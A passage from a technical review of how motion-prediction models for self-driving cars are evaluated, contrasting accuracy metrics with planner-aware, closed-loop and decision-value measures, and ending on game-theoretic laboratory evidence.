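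These scores favor different forecasts. Crowding several paths around the likeliest endpoint lowers the distance error, while spreading them over different maneuvers makes it more likely that one lands in the window. Some teams train a separate model for each score. Knoche and colleagues trained one model on log loss to predict the probability of every endpoint, then used those probabilities to calculate the best six paths for each score. The model had the best results on every metric in the Waymo benchmark. This is the two-stage approach with a benchmark score in place of a driving cost, so it supports the argument that one accurate model can serve many objectives. However, the calculation depends on accurate probabilities, and applying it to another model, QCNet, revealed a mismatch in that model's probabilities.

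### What the best of six paths leaves out

Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road. One forecaster had given the exact path a probability of 0.02. Another had given a probability of 0.60 to a crossing path that ends half a meter from the right place. The first has a minFDE of 0 and the second 0.5 meters. But the braking car from the first worked example stops only when the probability of crossing exceeds 0.05, so using the first forecast, it would drive on. The Argoverse version correctly scores the second forecast as better, with 0.66 against 0.96 for the first. The survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) lists minFDE and the ordinary miss rate among the common scores that ignore confidence.

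Adding confidence to the score doesn't account for the direction of an error. Suppose a cyclist will pass 1.5 meters from the car's path, and the planner brakes whenever the forecast gap is less than 1 meter. A forecast of 0.5 meters causes a needless stop, while a forecast of 2.5 meters changes nothing, although both are wrong by 1 meter. If the cyclist will instead pass at 0.5 meters, overestimating the gap by 1 meter is the dangerous error, because the car won't brake when it should.

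The scores also treat every road user as equally relevant. In *Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving*, McAllister, Wulfe and colleagues (2022) give the example of one pedestrian ahead of the car and one behind it. The scene's log loss is the sum of the losses for both pedestrians, so a good forecast for the one behind can offset a bad forecast for the one ahead. A task-aware metric avoids this by weighting each prediction error according to its effect on the planner's choice.

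### Comparing the car's plans

One way to measure that effect is to run the planner twice, once with the predictions and once with the truth, and compare the two plans. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, did this for object detectors, the software that finds cars and people in sensor data. The same comparison could use forecast paths instead of detected objects. Their score is the planning KL divergence, or PKL:

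PKL = sum over *t* of KL( *p*(*x*ₜ | true objects) ‖ *p*(*x*ₜ | detected objects) ).

Here *p*(*x*ₜ | …) is the planner's distribution over where the car will be at time *t*. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between two distributions' probabilities, and it is zero when they are identical. Suppose that with the true objects, the planner gives the car a 90% chance of continuing and a 10% chance of stopping. If the detector reports a truck that isn't there, the chances become 20% and 80%, and the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8) = 1.15. A false detection in a nearby parking lot that leaves the plan unchanged adds nothing to the divergence.

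PKL requires a planner that produces probabilities, so Philion and colleagues trained a neural network to predict where a car would go next, using 1.2 million vehicle paths from nuScenes, a set of 1,000 recorded drives in Boston and Singapore. They then showed online workers pairs of clips with different detection errors in the same scene, choosing pairs that PKL and the standard nuScenes detection score ranked in opposite order. In 79% of 730 responses, the workers agreed with PKL about which errors were more dangerous. Some workers' comments suggested that they had not understood the task, and the survey tested people's intuitions about danger rather than how a car would drive.

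*The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) shows how far PKL can depart from accuracy. One detector had nearly the same precision when the car was stationary as when it was moving slowly (0.49 and 0.51), but its PKL was 0.13 when stationary and 1.35 when moving, because missing an object matters less when the car is standing still. The paper also identifies a weakness in the planner, which isn't given the car's route and so may be unable to determine whether to turn left or right at an intersection. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) adds that PKL can miss errors that greatly change the cost of a plan, because it compares only the resulting plans, and a small shift in position can be enough to scrape a parked car.

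### Weighting errors by the planner's sensitivity

Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, object that a poor PKL could be caused by the planner rather than the detector. Their planning-informed metrics need a cost function but no particular planner. The function adds up penalties for leaving the lane, steering or braking hard, and coming close to the current or forecast positions of other road users. Ivanovic and Pavone weight these penalties so that the recorded paths of human drivers have nearly the lowest total penalty of the available paths.

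The sensitivity *g*ₐ is the rate at which the cost changes when the predicted position of road user *a* shifts slightly. The metric is then

planning-informed error = average over *a* of *f*(*g*ₐ) × errorₐ,

where the error can be displacement error or another standard measure. One choice of *f* is 1 plus the road user's share of the total sensitivity. If a single pedestrian accounts for all of it, that pedestrian's error counts double.

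In a simulated head-on encounter, Ivanovic and Pavone compared two forecasts of the oncoming vehicle with the same displacement error. The forecast that veered into the car's path had a sensitivity of 0.90, the one that steered away had 0.21, and the vehicle's true path had 0.57. They weighted each error by 1 + max(0, *g* − *g*_true), where *g* is the forecast's sensitivity and *g*_true is the true path's. The weight is 1.33 for the first forecast and 1 for the second, so the second forecast's weighted error is 25% lower.

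That weight adds a penalty for false alarms but not for missed dangers. A forecast that wrongly shows the oncoming vehicle moving away understates the risk but gets no extra penalty. If a forecast puts a crossing pedestrian far from the car, the sensitivity there can be close to zero, leaving only the ordinary displacement error. A safety metric would also need to use the sensitivity at the true position.

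On nuScenes, Ivanovic and Pavone found that the road users closest to the car often had little influence on its plan, since many were pedestrians on sidewalks. Distance is therefore a poor substitute for measuring how sensitive the plan is to each road user. Trajectron++, a leading forecaster, was most accurate for the vehicles that most affected the plan, which is encouraging for models trained on accuracy. Neither experiment tested whether a car drives better with the forecasters that score better on the metric.

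### Training on the errors that change the car's controls

McAllister and colleagues used the planner to weight the training loss. For each road user *n* in a recorded scene, the algorithm

1. runs the planner with everyone's true path, which gives the controls *u*;
2. replaces the path of road user *n* with one sampled from the forecaster, and runs the planner again to get *û*ₙ;
3. repeats the second step with several samples and keeps the largest change in the controls, *w*ₙ = max ‖*u* − *û*ₙ‖;
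4. trains the forecaster to minimize the sum over *n* of *w*ₙ × log lossₙ.

Each person's weight depends on the largest change that any of their plausible paths would make to what the car does. A pedestrian behind the car therefore gets a weight near zero, while anyone who merely might step out gets a high weight. The method only requires running the planner, so it also works with planners too complicated to differentiate. A variant takes the weights from a neural network trained to imitate the planner.

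The forecasters were tested in CARLA, a driving simulator, where a car drove 200 meters along a road that pedestrians sometimes crossed. Pedestrians crossed more often in the test than in training.

| Training objective | Collisions in 100 runs | Average displacement error | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss, equal weights | 11 | 2.09 m | 9.97 m/s |
| Log loss, weighted by the average change in controls | 7 | 2.29 m | 8.86 m/s |
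| Log loss, weighted by the largest change in controls | 1 | 2.14 m | 9.46 m/s |
| Log loss, weighted by the planner's gradient | 4 | 1.98 m | 9.53 m/s |
| Error in the controls only | 14 | 3.48 m | 10.45 m/s |
| None (the simulator's true probabilities) | 2 | 1.58 m | 10.54 m/s |

Weighting by the largest change cut collisions from 11 to 1, although displacement error rose slightly and the car drove about 5% slower. The drop from 11 to 1 is unlikely to be chance, but the difference between 1 and 4 collisions could be. Accuracy still mattered. The least accurate forecaster, trained only on its effect on the controls, had the most collisions, while the true probabilities led to only two. Those two are understandable, because the planner received only five sampled paths per pedestrian, which could miss a rare crossing. Some of the benefit of weighting may come from the test itself, since extra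 weight on people who might cross helps more when crossings become more common.

Newer methods train the forecaster and planner together. *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (2026) adds up a prediction loss, a penalty on the car's plan, and the distance between that plan and a human driver's path. *Unified Prediction and Planning via Conflict-Aware Disjoint Parameter Training* (2026) adds a penalty to the forecaster's loss when its predicted paths come too close to the car's planned path. A forecaster could lower such a penalty by predicting that everyone will get out of the way. That method's final training stage drops the collision penalty and uses displacement error alone, which should limit this.

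### Regret in hindsight

After a drive, developers know what everyone did and can work out what the car should have done. Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024), in *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, use this hindsight to find the forecasting errors that led to bad decisions. They start with ordinary regret, but calculate it with rewards instead of costs, based on what people actually did. The calculation requires the planner's reward function and a list of alternative actions.

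Rewards from different scenes may not be comparable. In one simulated scene, a car expected a stopped truck to drive off, changed lanes and crashed, for a regret of 11.4. In another, it swerved sharply to avoid traffic at an intersection, for a regret of 11.7. Nakamura and colleagues therefore convert rewards into probabilities:

*P*(*a*) = exp(*R*(*a*)) / sum over *a′* of exp(*R*(*a′*)),

regret = highest *P*(*a*) − *P*(action taken).

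The crash now has a regret of 0.56 and the swerve 0.34. This version also works for planners that have no reward function but assign probabilities to actions. Its drawback is that the score depends partly on how many good alternatives the planner had. If ten safe actions are equally good, none can have a probability above 0.1, so even a crash would have a regret of at most 0.1.

Hindsight can also make sensible caution look like a mistake. When the braking car stops for a pedestrian who has a 0.10 chance of crossing, its regret is 1 in the nine cases out of ten where nobody crosses. Over many such scenes, braking still has a lower average regret than driving on, 0.9 compared with 1.9. But developers who select individual scenes by their regret may include some where both the forecast and the decision were reasonable.

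Among 96 simulated scenes started from nuScenes recordings, the 20 with the highest displacement error overlapped only 35% with those flagged by regret. In one scene with high displacement error but low regret, the forecaster kept predicting that a faraway vehicle would change lanes. Nakamura and colleagues then trained the forecaster further on different sets of scenes. The table gives results for three high-regret scenes held back for testing.

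| Scenes used for further training | Average displacement error | Collision cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 10.8 |
| 20 with the lowest regret | 0.386 | 7.5 |
| 20 chosen at random | 0.366 | 7.2 |
| 20 with the highest regret | 0.333 | 3.8 |
| All 76 | 0.326 | 1.2 |

The high-regret scenes were the most useful 20, cutting the collision cost by 65%, but using all the data was better still. In the three high-regret test scenes, displacement error and collision cost fell in the same order, so accuracy was a good guide. In the 17 low-regret test scenes, displacement error fell in that order again, but collision cost did not. Three scenes are too few to settle the matter, but the pattern fits the idea that accuracy matters mainly where a wrong forecast can change the decision.

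### Rewarding a spread of paths in dangerous scenes

Da, Isele and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, argue that a forecaster should be accurate on an open highway but should cover many possible maneuvers at a busy intersection. Their score is

score = *P*_c × spread − (1 − *P*_c) × displacement error,

where *P*_c is a neural network's estimate of the probability that the scene is critical. To measure spread, they fit a distribution to the forecast positions at each moment and take the square root of the determinant of its covariance matrix, which is proportional to the area the positions cover. If the positions have a standard deviation of 2 meters along the road and 0.5 meters across it, the spread is 1. Calculating the score takes no information from the planner.

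The score was tested on 9,059 nuScenes scenes, using a standard planner with each of three forecasters. It correlated with a combined measure of driving safety, comfort and efficiency at 0.18 to 0.27. Displacement error, reversed so that higher means more accurate, correlated with the same measure at −0.34 to −0.42, so the car tended to drive better in scenes where the forecasts were less accurate.

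These correlations are weak support for the new score. Displacement error was more strongly correlated with driving performance than the new score was, but larger errors went with better driving. Differences between scenes are a likelier explanation than worse forecasts causing better driving. For example, fast, free-flowing traffic could produce both larger forecasting errors and more efficient driving. The correlations also compare scenes for one forecaster at a time, so they don't show whether the score would pick the best of several forecasters.

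Another problem is that the spread term doesn't depend on where anyone went. When *P*_c is 1, a forecaster can raise its score by scattering paths at random. Da and colleagues suggest capping the spread at the distance a road user could physically cover, which would rule out impossible paths but not implausible ones.

### Deliberately pessimistic forecasts

Nishimura, Mercat and colleagues (2022), in *RAP*, trained a forecaster to overstate dangerous behavior on purpose, so that an ordinary planner, which minimizes average cost, would act cautiously. The training needs the planner's cost function and the car's intended path, because a pedestrian's movement is dangerous only in relation to where the car is going. The pessimistic forecast has to satisfy

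average cost under the pessimistic forecast = average cost of the worst outcomes under the original forecast.

A caution level *σ* sets the share of outcomes that count as the worst, which is 10% at *σ* = 0.9. Training searches for the forecast closest to the original among those that satisfy the equation.

Suppose the original forecast gives a pedestrian a 0.02 chance of stepping out, and a collision has a loss of 20. The worst 10% of outcomes are the 2% with a collision and 8% without one, so their average loss is 4. To match that average, the pessimistic forecast must raise the probability of stepping out to 0.20. A car that brakes when the probability exceeds 0.05 will now brake whenever the original probability exceeds 0.005, as if a collision had a loss of 200. Pessimism of this kind changes the judgment about how bad each error is, but the change is hidden in the forecast.

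Whether this pessimism helps depends on how much the original forecast underestimated the danger. Braking has a loss of 1. If 0.02 was right, driving on would have had an expected loss of only 0.4, so braking was the worse choice. If the true chance was 0.10, driving on would have had an expected loss of 2, and braking was better.

Nishimura and colleagues tested it in 500 simulated encounters with a crossing pedestrian. They trained the forecaster on pedestrians walking at normal speed, then slowed the pedestrians by 25%, which put them in the car's way more often. The cost in the table rises as the car comes closer to a collision.

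| Forecast | Planner | Sampled paths | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 64 | 0.44 |
| Original | Cautious | 64 | 0.37 |
| Pessimistic | Ordinary | 64 | 0.34 |
| Original | Cautious | 1 | 0.46 |
| Pessimistic | Ordinary | 1 | 0.34 |

A cautious planner using 64 paths sampled from the unaltered forecast achieved most of the same benefit. The pessimistic forecast had a clear advantage when the planner could examine only a few paths, because a small sample from the unaltered forecast may contain no dangerous ones. Putting the caution in the forecast therefore mainly saves computing time on the road.

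On recorded traffic from Waymo, making the forecaster pessimistic (*σ* = 0.95) raised the final error of the best of its 16 paths from 3.82 meters to 10.13 meters. A benchmark that scores forecasters by their best path would rank the pessimistic one far lower, although a planner may be safer with it.

Pessimistic forecasts can also make a car unnecessarily cautious. The simulated comparison measured collision risk but not delay, so it doesn't show how much the caution slowed the car's progress. Nishimura and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts are too pessimistic in one respect, because they predict each road user separately and ignore how people avoid one another. In a crowd, a planner that assumes the worst about everyone could freeze like the robots described earlier. In the Waymo test, the forecaster also had to predict the car's intended path, and in one scene it predicted a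 danger to a path the car never took. At the highest caution level, the forecaster underestimated risk, although it was designed to overestimate it.

### One planner and a fixed recording

A score that depends on a planner can change when the planner does. In the earlier example of the cyclist who will pass 1.5 meters from the car's path, the same forecast could receive different scores under two planners that require different gaps.

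| Forecast | Planner that brakes for gaps under 1 m | Planner that brakes for gaps under 2 m |
|---|---|---|
| Truth: 1.5 m | Drives on | Brakes |
| One meter toward the lane: 0.5 m | Brakes needlessly | Brakes |
| One meter away from the lane: 2.5 m | Drives on | Fails to brake |

The harmful error is the one toward the lane with the first planner and the one away from the lane with the second. A company that widened its safety margin would have to recalculate its scores and might have to retrain its forecaster. Forecasting errors can also go undetected when the planner is limited. If it never reacts to cyclists in the next lane, the method of McAllister and colleagues gives those cyclists no weight, even if a better planner would use an accurate forecast of them. The cost function of Ivanovic and Pavone isn't tied to one planner, but it still represents one set of priorities, inferred from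 how people drove in Boston and Singapore.

Another limit of recordings is that the road users in them can't react to a different plan. PKL covers only a few seconds, so Philion and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that other road users won't respond to the car in that time. The assumption is less reasonable for a merge. Suppose a car is waiting to merge into a gap in a busy lane, and the recorded driver behind the gap keeps a steady speed because nobody pulls in. If a forecaster correctly predicts that this driver would slow down for a merging car, the planner chooses to merge. Hindsight regret, calculated with the driver's recorded speed, then counts the merge as a collision and waiting as the right decision.

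## Testing road-user forecasts with a planner in the loop

In a closed-loop test, a merging car can pull into a gap, and the simulator shows what happens next. The score depends on collisions, progress and comfort rather than on distance from a recorded path.

### When other drivers react to the car

*What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested eight forecasters in SUMMIT, a simulator that fills real street maps with dense and sometimes unruly traffic. Two of the forecasters assume constant velocity or constant acceleration, two look up the most similar recorded movements, and four are neural networks. The study ran each forecaster with two planners, which set the car's speed along a 50-meter route. The simpler planner, RVO, treats forecasts as certain and plans only a short time ahead. The other, DESPOT, allows for uncertainty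 and for the effect of the car's actions on other road users. The driving score averages measures of how rarely the car came within 1 meter of someone, how fast it drove, and how smoothly it drove.

Tran and colleagues measured each forecaster's displacement error both on recordings that the forecaster had no influence on (static error) and on drives in which the car used that forecaster (dynamic error). They call the difference between the two the dynamics gap. The errors can differ because forecasts affect traffic. If a forecaster wrongly predicts that a driver in the next lane will hold back, the car may speed up, and the other driver may then brake in a way that no recording contains.

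Static error had no significant correlation with the driving score under either planner. With DESPOT, forecasters with higher static error tended to produce better driving. Using dynamic error moved the correlation in the expected direction, by 0.77 with RVO and 1.16 with DESPOT. Perfect agreement would have required shifts of 1.00 and 1.65, so Tran and colleagues attribute 77% of the mismatch with RVO and 70% with DESPOT to the dynamics gap.

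Those percentages are imprecise because there were only eight forecasters and the explanations overlap. With RVO, scoring the best of several forecast paths instead of a single one moved the correlation by 0.70, so the two changes together would account for more than the whole mismatch. Dynamic error and the driving score also come from the same drives, so poor driving can cause forecasting errors as well as result from them. For example, a car that brakes abruptly may make the traffic around it harder to predict.

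### Computing time

DESPOT compares many possible futures before each move and needs new forecasts for each one, so it can compare fewer futures when the forecaster is slow. To measure this effect, Tran and colleagues gave the planner 0.03 seconds, 0.33 seconds or 1 second of computing time for every 0.03 seconds of simulated driving. Only the shortest allowance matches real-time driving. The table shows five of the eight forecasters.

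| Forecaster | Time per forecast | Score with 0.03 s | Score with 0.33 s | Score with 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.001 s | 0.753 | 0.771 | 0.761 |
| Constant acceleration | 0.001 s | 0.739 | 0.774 | 0.779 |
| LSTM, a simple neural network | 0.010 s | 0.644 | 0.753 | 0.766 |
| HiVT, a network that also uses the map | 0.024 s | 0.616 | 0.730 | 0.753 |
| Most similar recorded movements | 0.224 s | 0.526 | 0.648 | 0.692 |

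In 0.03 seconds, the planner can run about 30 constant-velocity forecasts, three LSTM forecasts or one HiVT forecast. With a full second, the LSTM scored slightly higher than constant velocity, and HiVT nearly matched it. Constant acceleration still had the highest score, so slowness explains most, but not all, of the networks' disadvantage. Displacement error doesn't measure computing time, and faster hardware would change these results without changing any forecaster's accuracy.

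### Eight forecasters and two planners

The top 100 entries on the Argoverse 2 leaderboard differ in error by less than 15 centimeters. In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) tested whether improvements of this size lead to better driving. They used nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving, and selected 50 scenes of 15 seconds each, including merges, lane changes and pedestrian crossings. In every scene, the car and another road user were at some point on course to reach the same spot within three seconds of each other. The other road users followed their recorded paths and did not react to the car.

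Bouzidi and colleagues compared three neural networks, a smaller version of each, constant-motion forecasts, and perfect forecasts taken from the recordings. The largest network, MTR, has 65.2 million parameters, and its smaller version, MTR-Mini, has 9.3 million, or 86% fewer.

Each forecaster supplied predictions to two planners. The simpler one uses only the most probable path of each road user. The contingency planner makes a separate plan for each of several possible futures, but all the plans begin with the same moves. For example, if a cyclist might swerve into the lane, the car can slow down slightly at first, then brake or continue depending on what the cyclist does.

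In the table, the error is the average displacement of the best of six paths, measured during the simulated drives. The driving score runs from 0 to 1, and any scene with an at-fault collision scores 0.

| Forecaster | Error | Score, simpler planner | Collisions | Score, contingency planner | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect forecasts | 0 m | 0.746 | 12% | 0.881 | 2% |
| MTR | 0.94 m | 0.697 | 12% | 0.818 | 8% |
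| MTR-Mini | 0.98 m | 0.697 | 16% | 0.850 | 2% |
| Wayformer | 0.87 m | 0.654 | 14% | 0.837 | 6% |
| Wayformer-Mini | 0.88 m | 0.693 | 10% | 0.836 | 4% |
| Autobot | 1.07 m | 0.585 | 14% | 0.790 | 8% |
| Autobot-Mini | 1.18 m | 0.580 | 14% | 0.805 | 4% |
| Constant motion | 1.52 m (2.93 m with one path) | 0.697 | 18% | 0.748 | 4% |

Perfect forecasts gave the best score with both planners, so accuracy has value, but the choice of planner mattered just as much. With the contingency planner, replacing constant-motion forecasts with perfect ones raised the score by 0.133. Switching from the simpler planner to the contingency planner, with perfect forecasts in both cases, raised it by 0.135. Constant-motion forecasts with the contingency planner therefore scored about as well as perfect forecasts with the simpler one.

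The simpler planner still had collisions in six scenes when given perfect forecasts, so forecasting errors cannot explain them. The planner may have made poor use of the forecasts, or the recorded road users may have kept going where real ones would have given way.

The percentages make the comparison between MTR and MTR-Mini look more conclusive than it is, because a single scene changes them by two points. With the contingency planner, MTR had collisions in four scenes and MTR-Mini in one. A collision sets a scene's score to zero, so MTR's three extra collisions could lower its average score by up to 0.06, more than the 0.032 gap between the two models. If the true collision rates were 8% and 2%, a study would need about 200 scenes per forecaster for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that MTR's greater accuracy improved driving, but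 it doesn't establish that MTR-Mini is safer.

The forecasters also ranked differently by collisions than by score. With the contingency planner, constant-motion forecasts led to half as many collisions as MTR but had the lowest score, partly because they led to the slowest and least smooth driving.

Using recorded road users gave every forecaster the same traffic, but it excluded the reactions that Tran and colleagues found important. It also favored the perfect forecasts, because they stayed correct even if the car cut in front of someone.

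### Stability from one forecast to the next

With the simpler planner, constant-motion forecasts tied with the best neural networks even though their error was much larger. Bouzidi and colleagues suggest that stability helps explain this. Suppose a forecaster gives an oncoming car a 51% chance of going straight and a 49% chance of turning left, then reverses these chances a tenth of a second later. The forecast has barely changed, and the best of its six paths is as accurate as before. The contingency planner considers both paths, but the simpler planner considers only the most probable one. It now has to plan for a left turn, and it may brake and accelerate repeatedly if the order keeps changing.

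To measure stability, Bouzidi and colleagues compared consecutive forecasts of where a road user would be at the same future moment:

change = ‖earlier forecast − later forecast‖ / current speed.

The change was about 1.1 for constant motion, between 2.6 and 3.2 for the MTR and Wayformer models, and 5.5 and 6.1 for the two Autobot models. The Autobot models scored far below the others with the simpler planner but came much closer with the contingency planner. They were also the least accurate of the networks, so instability may not be the only cause of their low scores. But constant motion had larger errors and still scored higher, which suggests that error was not the main problem.

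Tran and colleagues, by contrast, found only a weak relationship between forecast stability and driving performance with either planner. Both planners controlled only the car's speed, and RVO plans only a short time ahead, where forecasts can change less. These limits might explain the difference, but neither study varied stability while holding accuracy fixed.

### Matching a human driver's path

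Many developers train a network to predict where a human driver would take the car, then have the car follow that prediction, so the planner is itself a model of human behavior. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) compared how closely such planners match human drivers with how well they drive, using nuPlan's 0-to-100 scores. The open-loop score measures how close the planned path is to the human driver's over the next eight seconds, and the closed-loop scores measure safety, progress and comfort.

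| Planner | Match with the human path | Driving in recorded traffic | Driving in reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open, a small neural network | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed, which uses rules and forecasts | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| Exact replay of the human path | 100 | 94 | 80 |

PDM-Open matched human drivers best of all the planners, although it had no information about other road users, only the center of the route's lane and the car's recent motion. Those are often enough to predict a human driver, who usually stays in the lane at a similar speed. In closed loop, though, its small errors accumulated, and in one scene the car left the road. In that scene, the Intelligent Driver Model, the car-following rule also used as a training partner in the highway simulations, stayed safely on the road. Its open-loop score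 fell because it chose a different lane from the human driver.

PDM-Hybrid shows that accuracy can improve without any effect on driving. It adds a learned correction to PDM-Closed's path, but only to the part more than two seconds ahead. The correction doubled the open-loop score from 42 to 84, but the car drove identically because the simulator's controller uses only the first two seconds of the path.

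In the nuPlan benchmark, the simulated traffic that reacts to the planner also follows a version of the Intelligent Driver Model. The benchmark's paper, *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), warns that this may give an unfair advantage to a planner using the same model. That advantage can't explain the whole result, because the planner did about equally well in recorded traffic.

Forecasts of other road users still mattered. PDM-Closed generates 15 candidate paths and checks them against constant-velocity forecasts of nearby road users. When Dauner and colleagues removed those forecasts, its score in reacting traffic fell from 92 to 86. The experiment compared a crude forecast with none, so it doesn't show how much a better forecaster would add.

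### Waymo's scaling study

The best evidence that accuracy and driving improve together comes from Waymo, which operates driverless taxis. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained forecasters with 900,000 to 118 million parameters on about 447,000 hours of driving. They trained each one to minimize log loss when predicting the next 11 seconds of movement for eight road users at once. Log loss and displacement error both fell steadily as training compute increased more than a hundredfold.

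Baniodeh and colleagues then turned the forecasters into planners by briefly training each one further to predict only the Waymo car's path along a given route. In simulation, the model generated 128 possible paths every tenth of a second. The car took the first step of a path that was close to the others on average, with an adjustment for progress. The surrounding traffic mixed recorded road users with simulated ones that could react. The number of failed scenarios fell as training compute increased, along a curve similar to the one for log loss.

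The Waymo report responds directly to the studies by Dauner and Bouzidi and their colleagues, which compared models that differ in design, size and training objective. Any of these differences could affect driving, so Waymo kept the design and objective the same and changed only the scale. The concern about other differences is reasonable for MTR and Autobot, for example, which differ in stability as well as accuracy. It applies less to MTR and MTR-Mini, which have the same design, but their errors differed by only 4 centimeters, while Waymo's models covered a much wider range.

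In Waymo's study, the forecaster itself acts as the planner, so the study doesn't test how better forecasts affect a separate planner. It counts a scenario as a failure if the car collides or makes much more or much less progress than the human driver did. The two progress conditions reward similarity to a human driver, as the training does. The reported curve combines all three conditions, so it doesn't show how much collisions alone declined. Log loss and failures both fell as compute increased, so the study can't show whether log loss would identify the better driver among models trained with the same amount of compute.

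### Large and small differences in accuracy

Much of this evidence would be consistent if accuracy could separate good forecasters from poor ones but could not rank similar ones. The results of Bouzidi and colleagues support this for the contingency planner. The rank correlation between accuracy and driving score is 0.83 across all eight forecasters, but −0.20 among the four networks with errors between 0.87 and 0.98 meters. With the simpler planner, the correlation across all eight is only 0.37, so large differences in accuracy help less when the planner can't use them.

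*ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for updates to learned driving planners, found a similar pattern when comparing the planned path with the recorded one. For one planner, the rank correlation between changes in open-loop error and changes in driving performance was 0.78, but it fell to 0.29 when four updates after which the planner's driving collapsed were excluded.

For another planner, PlanTF, open-loop error ranked the 12 updates fairly well, with a correlation of 0.77. But all 12 made driving worse on every closed-loop measure, so a developer who released every update that lowered the error would have released six harmful ones. One update reduced the error by 1.5 meters while the driving score fell from 0.528 to 0.454. An error score can therefore rank updates reasonably well and still be wrong about whether any of them is better than the current version.

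The choice of open-loop metric also matters. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* collected published results for driving systems tested both open-loop and closed-loop. For seven systems, it reports a rank correlation of −0.36 between displacement error and driving score, although the numbers it lists give −0.14. With so few systems, neither value is distinguishable from zero. NAVSIM's open-loop score, which checks the planned path for collisions, progress and staying on the road, correlated at 0.90 with closed-loop driving performance across eight systems. It put only 3 of the 28 pairs of systems in the wrong order, and in each of those pairs the scores differed by at most 3 points, out of a range of about 10.

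Even large differences in accuracy don't always predict which model drives better. PDM-Open matched human drivers far better than the Intelligent Driver Model but drove far worse. It's also possible that forecasters with similar accuracy lead to equally good driving, which a test with 50 scenes can't rule out. If so, a developer could use accuracy to reject poor forecasters and then choose among the rest by computing time. In the tests by Bouzidi and colleagues, MTR took 60 milliseconds per forecast and MTR-Mini took 37.

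Average driving scores can hide important forecasting failures. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained driving networks on increasing amounts of data and found that the networks' closed-loop performance improved. They then applied simple classifiers to each network's internal activity to read its forecast of where nearby vehicles would be one to four seconds later. In near-collisions, the networks often represented the critical vehicle's future position too late. When the researchers changed the internal activity to correct such a forecast, the network's planned path became safer. This result is more direct evidence than a correlation would be that accurate forecasts at critical moments improve plans, although the researchers measured the effect on plans read from the network, not on completed drives.

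Closed-loop scores can be misleading as well. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) found that the comfort score in Bench2Drive, a widely used simulator benchmark, mostly measured how long a car stood still. Across eight models, the score's correlation with stationary time was 0.97. The benchmark's default controller could also replace a model's steering with its own. Bench2Drive's main driving score can also vary by about 5 points out of 100 between runs of the same system, which is more than the gap between many systems ranked next to each other in published comparisons.

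## Laboratory data on human opponents and partners

Laboratory games with known payoffs are much simpler than traffic, but the behavior in them comes from people, not from another model.

### The economic value of a theory

An early measure of decision quality comes from behavioral economics. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, defined the economic value of a theory as

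economic value = payoff from the best response to the theory's predictions − average payoff that players earned.

A player who knew how often the others would make each choice would earn the highest possible payoff. Regret is the difference between that payoff and the payoff from using the theory.

Researchers compared Nash equilibrium, in which all players predict each other correctly, with the cognitive hierarchy model. In that model, some players choose at random, others choose the best response to random play, and more sophisticated players choose the best response to a mix of the less sophisticated ones. The model fits many games when players take an average of about 1.5 steps of reasoning. In one game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the number closest to two-thirds of the average wins. In equilibrium everyone picks 0, but real groups usually average between 20 and 35.

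In another game, if the first player chooses the top row, the second player gets 66 for choosing left and 31 for choosing right. If the first player chooses the bottom row, the second player gets 60 for left and 88 for right. 92% of first players chose top and 8% bottom, so the average payoff was 65.5 for left and 35.6 for right. Because 36% of second players chose right, the average across all second players was 54.7. Equilibrium predicts that all first players will choose top, while the cognitive hierarchy model predicts that 82% will. The best response to either prediction is left, so both theories have an economic value of 10.8 here (65.5 minus 54.7).

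The table compares the theories on five sets of games. For each set, the cognitive hierarchy forecasts use an average number of steps estimated from the other four. The last two columns give economic value as a share of the largest possible gain.

| Games | Squared error, equilibrium | Squared error, cognitive hierarchy | Value, equilibrium | Value, cognitive hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix games, first set | 0.088 | 0.042 | 10% | 26% |
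| Matrix games, second set | 0.204 | 0.034 | 39% | 71% |
| Matrix games, third set | 0.137 | 0.024 | 35% | 52% |
| Games with mixed equilibria | 0.039 | 0.022 | −4% | 35% |
| Market entry | 0.0049 | 0.0046 | 3% | 17% |

The more accurate theory was also the more valuable one in every set, but the difference in accuracy was a poor guide to the difference in value. In the market entry games, the two theories were almost equally accurate, yet the cognitive hierarchy model was worth five times as much.

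Acting on equilibrium predictions lost money in the games with mixed equilibria, even though the predictions were more accurate there than in any of the matrix games. In a mixed equilibrium, players randomize, and every action they use has the same expected payoff. In one of these games, equilibrium predicts that opponents will choose their third option 67% of the time, which would make a player's three actions equally good. Opponents actually chose it 83% of the time, so the three actions paid −0.75, −0.57 and −0.17. The cognitive hierarchy model predicted 84%, which was close enough to identify the best action.

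### Guarding targets against a rational attacker

In a security game, like the one between the ranger and the poachers, a defender divides a limited number of guards among several targets, and an attacker who knows the plan chooses where to strike. Perrault, Wilder and colleagues (2019) use a small example in *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* to show how an inaccurate model of the attacker can lead to the best defense.

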